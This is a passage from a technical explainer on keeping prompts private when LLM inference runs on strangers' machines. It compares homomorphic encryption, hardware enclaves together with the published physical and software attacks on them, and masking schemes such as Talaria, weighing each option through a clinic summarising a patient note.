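These systems still need too much memory to run well on a swarm of home computers. Themis needed 58.9 GiB of graphics memory, far more than a consumer card has. Huang and colleagues calculated that one layer of BERT-Base could take 112 GB in the older system they tested, because ciphertexts can be thousands of times larger than the data. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) also name memory among the main obstacles to practical use, and spread the work over several graphics processors.

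### Bel-0

Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and produces about two tokens per second, or 1.7 according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. A 100-token summary of the clinic's note would take about a minute. The request would add about 0.5 MB of network traffic, and the whole exchange about 1.4 MB. Multi-party protocols sent tens of gigabytes for much smaller models.

The prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The clinic's 50-token note fits, but a long letter would not. Bel-0 also serves only one user at a time and can't continue a conversation.

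The public demonstration doesn't yet protect anyone's data. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext, including Belfort, can decrypt it. This contradicts De Poorter's statement that "only the user holds the key". Belfort offers sample questions about lab results and family history on the demonstration page under the words "Try a sensitive question", but also warns there, "Do not submit real sensitive data."

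Belfort chose a shared key to save storage. Each secret key has its own evaluation keys, which take up about 45 GB on the server. These let the server multiply and refresh ciphertexts but not decrypt them. Some testers have used Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans to give every user or organisation one. At 20 megabits per second, the clinic would need five hours to upload its evaluation keys to one server. In a swarm, it would have to send them to every peer that computes on its ciphertexts.

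### How large is the slowdown?

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, April 2026) estimates that fully homomorphic encryption is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference for models with more than 100 million parameters. They did not measure this on a language model, and the paper doesn't specify whether the estimate compares latency or throughput. The two comparisons give very different results for Bel-0.

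- A single user waits about 23 times as long for each token as with an ordinary model of similar size on one consumer graphics card, which produced 39 tokens per second in Cunningham's tests. But Bel-0 uses eight much more powerful processors.
- The same hardware produces far less text. *99.5k tps on a B200* reports 99,500 tokens per second for unencrypted Llama 3.1 8B on one processor. Eight of them could produce about 470,000 times as many tokens as Bel-0.

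The second ratio is so large partly because an ordinary server handles many requests together, while Bel-0 handles one at a time. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one processor could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens.

Agyemang and colleagues estimate that multi-party computation is 100 to 1,000 times slower than unprotected computation. In Thomas and colleagues' tests of Cascade, BERT-Base took 0.09 seconds without protection. The times in the first row of Huang and colleagues' table are about 90 times as long on a local network and 2,600 times as long over the slower internet connection. These ratios are rough because the hardware differed, but they suggest that the older estimate is too low for distant servers.

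*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes encrypted systems as "far from practical deployment". That remains accurate for long documents and the largest models, but Bel-0's speed makes it too pessimistic for short documents that can wait a minute.

### What encryption leaves exposed

The server still sees each request's time, size and network address. Themis treats the number of tokens as public. If the client picks each token, or the server streams the answer one token at a time, the server can also count the tokens in the answer. If the server picks the tokens, it can't tell when an encrypted answer has ended, so it could hide the length by running for a fixed number of tokens.

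Padding works better here than with readable vectors, because the peer can't recognise an encrypted padding token and leave it out of its count. Timing should also reveal less about the content. In AR-HE, the amount of refreshing depends on the number of tokens, not their content.

The clinic's choice of peers also stays visible, even when expert selection is encrypted. However, peers gain nothing by pooling ciphertexts, because none has the secret key. This resistance to collusion is the main advantage of encryption over secret sharing in an open swarm.

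Neither method ensures that the answer is correct. In the secret-sharing example, the second server could return 89 instead of 88, and the clinic would get 22 instead of 21. In the toy encryption scheme, the server could add 1 to the ciphertext of the sum, and the clinic would read 6 instead of 5. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model and return the result as a valid ciphertext. Some multi-party protocols attach a check value to every share to detect such changes, but this adds overhead.

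The clinic could also send requests whose answers it already knows. A peer can't tell an encrypted test from a real note, so it can't choose to alter results only for real notes. But if it alters 1 percent of its results at random, 100 tests have only a 63 percent chance of catching it.

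## Trusted enclaves on machines owned by strangers

An enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. A peer with an enclave can process the clinic's note far faster than it could under encryption, and can give the clinic evidence of which program produced the answer. But the clinic has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, even though in a swarm the person it suspects has physical possession of the chip.

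### How an enclave receives the note

Some enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protect part of one program. Others, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of the protected memory. In many designs, the processor also encrypts whatever it writes there.

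Suppose the clinic wants a peer to summarise its note inside an enclave.

1. The peer loads the program, and the processor computes a measurement of it. This is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. The program generates a pair of keys inside the enclave and keeps the private one there.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the enclave's public key and a random number that the clinic has just sent. The random number stops the peer from reusing an old report. The signed report is the attestation.
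4. The clinic checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with that of the program it expects.
5. If everything matches, the clinic encrypts the note with a fresh key, locks that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both.
6. The enclave unlocks the key, decrypts the note, runs the model and encrypts the summary before returning it.

The check in step 4 also covers the machine's state. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a verifier can confirm the firmware version and patch level before it sends anything sensitive.

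If the enclave works, the clinic doesn't need a codebook or a secret rotation, because it can send the text itself. If the model is too large for one machine, every peer in the chain needs an enclave, since any peer without one would receive a readable vector for every token.

### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started a particular program, provided nobody else has the signing key. It doesn't show that the program is safe. A program that copied every note into an ordinary log file would still have a valid attestation, and the clinic would discover the problem only by reading the code.

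An attestation also doesn't show where the machine is or whether anyone has tampered with it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (trusted execution environments, or enclaves) calls for separate evidence of this, in the form of a signed statement of who controls the hardware and whether they protect it from tampering. Until 2025, many designers assumed that a correct attestation covered this too.

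### Attacks by the machine's owner

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on server enclaves. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Targets | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
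| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. Estimates of how long their attack takes range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a peer's owner already has.

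All three attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the memory can match encrypted values to their contents, much as a peer can collect the entries of a private codebook.

Stealing attestation keys does more damage than exposing one machine's memory. Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel server with the highest trust status and used it to sign attestations for programs that ran without any enclave. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. As a result, they could run a language model chat program that had no protection but still passed the checks for confidential computing.

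An attacker with a key stolen from one server can therefore run a fake enclave on an ordinary computer, and doesn't have to tamper with the machine that receives the clinic's note. The fake enclave would pass the clinic's checks in step 4, and the clinic would then encrypt the note for the attacker to read. The manufacturer's certificate links the stolen key to the chip it came from. A swarm could therefore limit the number of false identities by admitting each chip only once, though an attacker with even one false identity could still read every note sent to it.

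The clinic is also unlikely to find out. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warns that someone with access to a server's motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

### The manufacturers' replies

The manufacturers don't promise to protect against an owner who tampers with the hardware. Intel (2025) said that attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. It recommended an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. It did not say the mode protects against attacks that only observe memory, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack of that name extends to those newer processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted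 Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks.

Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted data differently on every write. But it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, compared with 1 TB on servers, and Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

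The main response has been to check who manages a machine. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner signs a certificate containing each machine's unique identifier, and the requester checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation. AMD has a similar arrangement for cloud companies. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, works with processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and lets any organisation vouch for its machines. It added about 5 milliseconds to each check in tests on Intel enclaves.

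These checks are useful if the clinic rents a server from a cloud company with guards and locked doors, but they can't make a stranger's machine safe. The stranger could sign a certificate for their own computer, but it would prove only that the computer belongs to them. TEE Anchor's security argument assumes that attackers have no physical access to the organisation's machines. WireTap advises networks against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes", which would exclude most of an open swarm.

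Adding more peers doesn't help keep the note private either, because each additional enclave that holds the note is another place from which it could leak. Having several peers run the same job can make the clinic more confident of the answer, since one honest peer can expose a false result.

### Attacks by software alone

Some attacks need only software, with no physical access to the hardware. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gives a malicious host full access to the memory of virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the attack can also forge attestations and worked every time. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

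Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with updates, and the clinic can refuse machines that haven't installed them. But if an attacker has already taken a chip's root secret, an update may not make that chip's attestations trustworthy again.

Memory access patterns can also leak, as in Jo and colleagues' attack on an encrypted virtual machine. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets a host trace these patterns in Intel's TDX. AMD considers similar attacks on its own processors outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and advises developers to write programs whose memory accesses don't reveal secrets. That is difficult for a mixture-of-experts model, because its choice of experts alone can reveal most of a text.

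### Home computers and graphics processors

Most home computers don't have a suitable enclave. Intel has discontinued SGX for consumer processors, and TDX and SEV-SNP are for servers. A large model also needs a graphics processor, and an enclave on the main processor doesn't protect data in the graphics processor's own memory.

Nvidia's H100 data-centre processor and a version of it, the H800, have a confidential mode that extends the protection to their memory and computation. Nvidia doesn't offer this mode on its GeForce cards for home computers, so a volunteer with a gaming PC can't provide it.

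The slowdown depends partly on how much data passes between the main processor and the graphics processor, because the machine has to encrypt it. If the model's weights stay on the graphics processor, little data needs to cross for each token, and the slowdown should be modest. Forough and colleagues still list the overhead for large language models as an open problem, so the clinic should time its own model with the mode on and off. Even a substantial slowdown would be small compared with that of computing on encrypted or secret-shared vectors.

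### Darkbloom

Darkbloom is a market for AI computing on strangers' Macs, now in public alpha. Eigen Labs, the company behind it, promises in *Cost-efficient private AI inference* that neither the coordinator that assigns requests nor the Mac's owner can read them, and lists four protections.

- The user's app encrypts each request, and only the chosen Mac can decrypt it.
- The Mac generates its key inside Apple's secure hardware, and its attestation leads back to Apple's root certificate.
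- The operating system prevents the owner from attaching a debugger to the program or inspecting its memory.
- Each Mac signs its responses, so users can check which machine produced them.

One machine runs the whole model, so the clinic would send an encrypted prompt and not hidden vectors.

Unlike a server enclave, this protection relies on macOS restrictions to stop the owner from reading the prompt. Apple's secure hardware protects the key, but the prompt is readable in the memory of a program that runs under macOS. The page also lists a "binary self-hash", which suggests that the program computes its own fingerprint, a task the processor performs in a server enclave. An owner who bypassed the macOS restrictions might be able to run altered software that reported the expected fingerprint.

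Eigen Labs says that Darkbloom removes the "practical software paths" to a user's data, and elsewhere that "every path inward is eliminated". The first claim is easier to defend because it leaves out physical attacks. Apple builds the memory into the same package as the processor, so an attacker has no memory slot for an interposer like those used in the server attacks. This probably makes a physical attack harder, but it isn't evidence that one would fail.

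Darkbloom would still protect the clinic much better than an ordinary Petals peer would, since that peer's owner can simply log what arrives. Whether that is enough for a patient's note depends on how much effort the clinic expects an owner to make to read it.

### What outside auditors can check

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published designs for private inference, in which a provider runs the model inside enclaves so that its own staff can't read the prompts. Miller reports that both companies released white papers and that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing the technology. Such designs rely on confidential computing from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Their stated aim is to let users verify that a provider keeps its privacy promises. A user's software can check the attestation before sending a prompt, and auditors can review the attestation later.

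These designs are meant to protect users from a provider's staff and from intruders. They don't solve the problem of a machine in a stranger's home. A large company also has more to lose than an anonymous peer if it is caught tampering with its own servers.

Miller describes how an outside auditor can examine such a service. If the provider publishes its source code, the auditor can build the program and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation. Public logs allow later checks of what ran on a given day. The auditor then looks for anything the host could change without altering the attestation. But a matching fingerprint only identifies the code, and auditors can overlook flaws in that code, as several cases from 2026 show.

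- **Phala**, which offers only enclave-based inference, was one of the providers caught in the planted-secret campaign. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. A developer had reported similar problems before.
- **NEAR AI** ran a program inside its enclaves with administrative controls that had no password. A company called teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images and flagged the missing password in August. It missed two other flaws, which an attacker used in November to run malicious code inside an enclave.
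- **Venice** resells private inference with end-to-end encryption. The key for encrypting each answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, so someone in control of Venice's servers could replace it with their own and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed this, including one by Miller.

NEAR AI's enclave correctly ran the code in its attestation, but that code was flawed. Venice's flaw was in how the service exchanged keys, so a perfect enclave wouldn't have prevented it.

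Volunteers do most of the checking of these services. Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind them, by zkSecurity in 2025, and no bug bounty that covers any of the providers.

Auditors also can't inspect everything that an attestation covers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines as a compiled program without source code. An auditor can confirm that a machine runs that firmware, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. Microsoft has published the source code for its corresponding layer, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it.

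### Masking vectors for an ordinary graphics processor

On a machine with an enclave but no confidential graphics processor, the enclave can keep the readable vectors and send masked versions to an ordinary graphics processor for the heavy matrix multiplications. Belikov and Fedotov's system masks the vectors by mixing them. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system developed for cloud services that adds a random mask instead.

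In Talaria, the client controls an enclave in the provider's cloud. The enclave runs the steps that don't use the model's weight matrices, such as normalisation, softmax and picking the next token. Whenever it needs to multiply its vectors *E* by a weight matrix *W*, it picks a secret mask *M* and sends *E* + *M* to the graphics processor, which returns (*E* + *M*)*W*. The enclave then subtracts *MW*:

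(*E* + *M*)*W* − *MW* = *EW* + *MW* − *MW* = *EW*

Suppose the vector is (2, 3), the mask is (50, −20), and *W* has rows (1, 2) and (4, 1). The enclave sends (52, −17), and the graphics processor returns (−16, 87). The mask multiplied by *W* is (−30, 80). The enclave subtracts this from the returned vector and gets (14, 7), the same as multiplying (2, 3) by *W* directly.

The enclave needs *MW* without revealing *M*, but Talaria also keeps *W* secret from the client. Huang and colleagues therefore build the masks from a public base, *M*<sub>pub</sub>, which has *m* rows of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width and *m* is smaller than *d*. The provider multiplies the base by *W* once, during setup, and gives the result to the enclave. For each token, the enclave picks new secret numbers *M*<sub>pvt</sub> and calculates

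*M* = *M*<sub>pvt</sub>*M*<sub>pub</sub> and *MW* = *M*<sub>pvt</sub>(*M*<sub>pub</sub>*W*)

In tests with Qwen3-8B, Luo and colleagues' classifier recovered 97.6 percent of prompt tokens without protection and 1.3 percent with Talaria. On patient notes, recovery fell from 98.6 to 1.5 percent. Talaria did not change the model's answers.

### What the mask leaves exposed

These results don't establish that the masks hide the vectors. Every mask is a combination of the same *m* public rows, and *m* is smaller than *d*, so the mask is always zero in some directions.

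For example, if the public base has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), no mask can change a vector's third number. Roopa and Roopa's displacements had a similar weakness, but the attacker first had to estimate the directions, whereas Talaria gives them to the provider.

For any public base, the provider can find a matrix *N* for which *M*<sub>pub</sub>*N* = 0, which is a routine task. Then

(*E* + *M*)*N* = *EN* + *M*<sub>pvt</sub>*M*<sub>pub</sub>*N* = *EN*

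The mask disappears no matter how large it is or how often the enclave changes *M*<sub>pvt</sub>. The provider learns *d* − *m* exact combinations of the numbers in each vector. With a width *d* of 4,096 and a base of *m* = 4,000 rows, that leaves 96 unmasked numbers per token, which can hold far more information than is needed to identify the token.

Huang and colleagues give the same warning in their appendix. If the noise stays in a known smaller space, they write, an attacker could "project onto the orthogonal complement and recover information about *E* exactly". They conclude that a mask must cover all *d* dimensions, and their security proof assumes that it does. The masks they describe can't do this, because *m* is smaller than *d*. They don't give the value of *m* they used, and none of the three attacks they tested begins by removing the masked directions. A classifier can easily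 fail on masked vectors that this simple projection would expose.

Making *m* equal to *d* would normally fix the leak, but the client could then calculate *W* from the public base and the provider's result. Talaria therefore can't fully protect both the input and the weights with this kind of mask. The clinic doesn't have this conflict if it uses an open-weight model, since *W* is already public.

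The amount of work would still be a problem. For a square weight matrix, multiplying one vector directly takes *d*² multiplications. Creating the mask and its correction takes 2*md*, which is less than *d*² only if *m* is below half of *d*, and that leaves more than half of the directions exposed. With *m* equal to *d*, the enclave would do twice as many multiplications as it would without any help.

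Huang and colleagues also exclude physical and side-channel attacks and assume that the provider follows the protocol. If the enclave ran on a stranger's machine, an owner with an interposer might be able to read the vectors before the enclave masked them.

The clinic could avoid this by using its own computer in place of the enclave and sending only masked vectors to peers. With an open-weight model, it could generate completely random masks, compute *MW* for each one overnight, and use each mask once. This would hide the vectors completely if done with whole-number arithmetic, as in secret sharing. But each layer needs about four separate exchanges, two for attention and two for the feed-forward network, so 32 layers at 80 milliseconds per exchange would take about 10 seconds per token. The overnight preparation would also take as much matrix multiplication as running the model, so a clinic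 with enough computing power to do it could summarise the notes overnight on its own machine instead.
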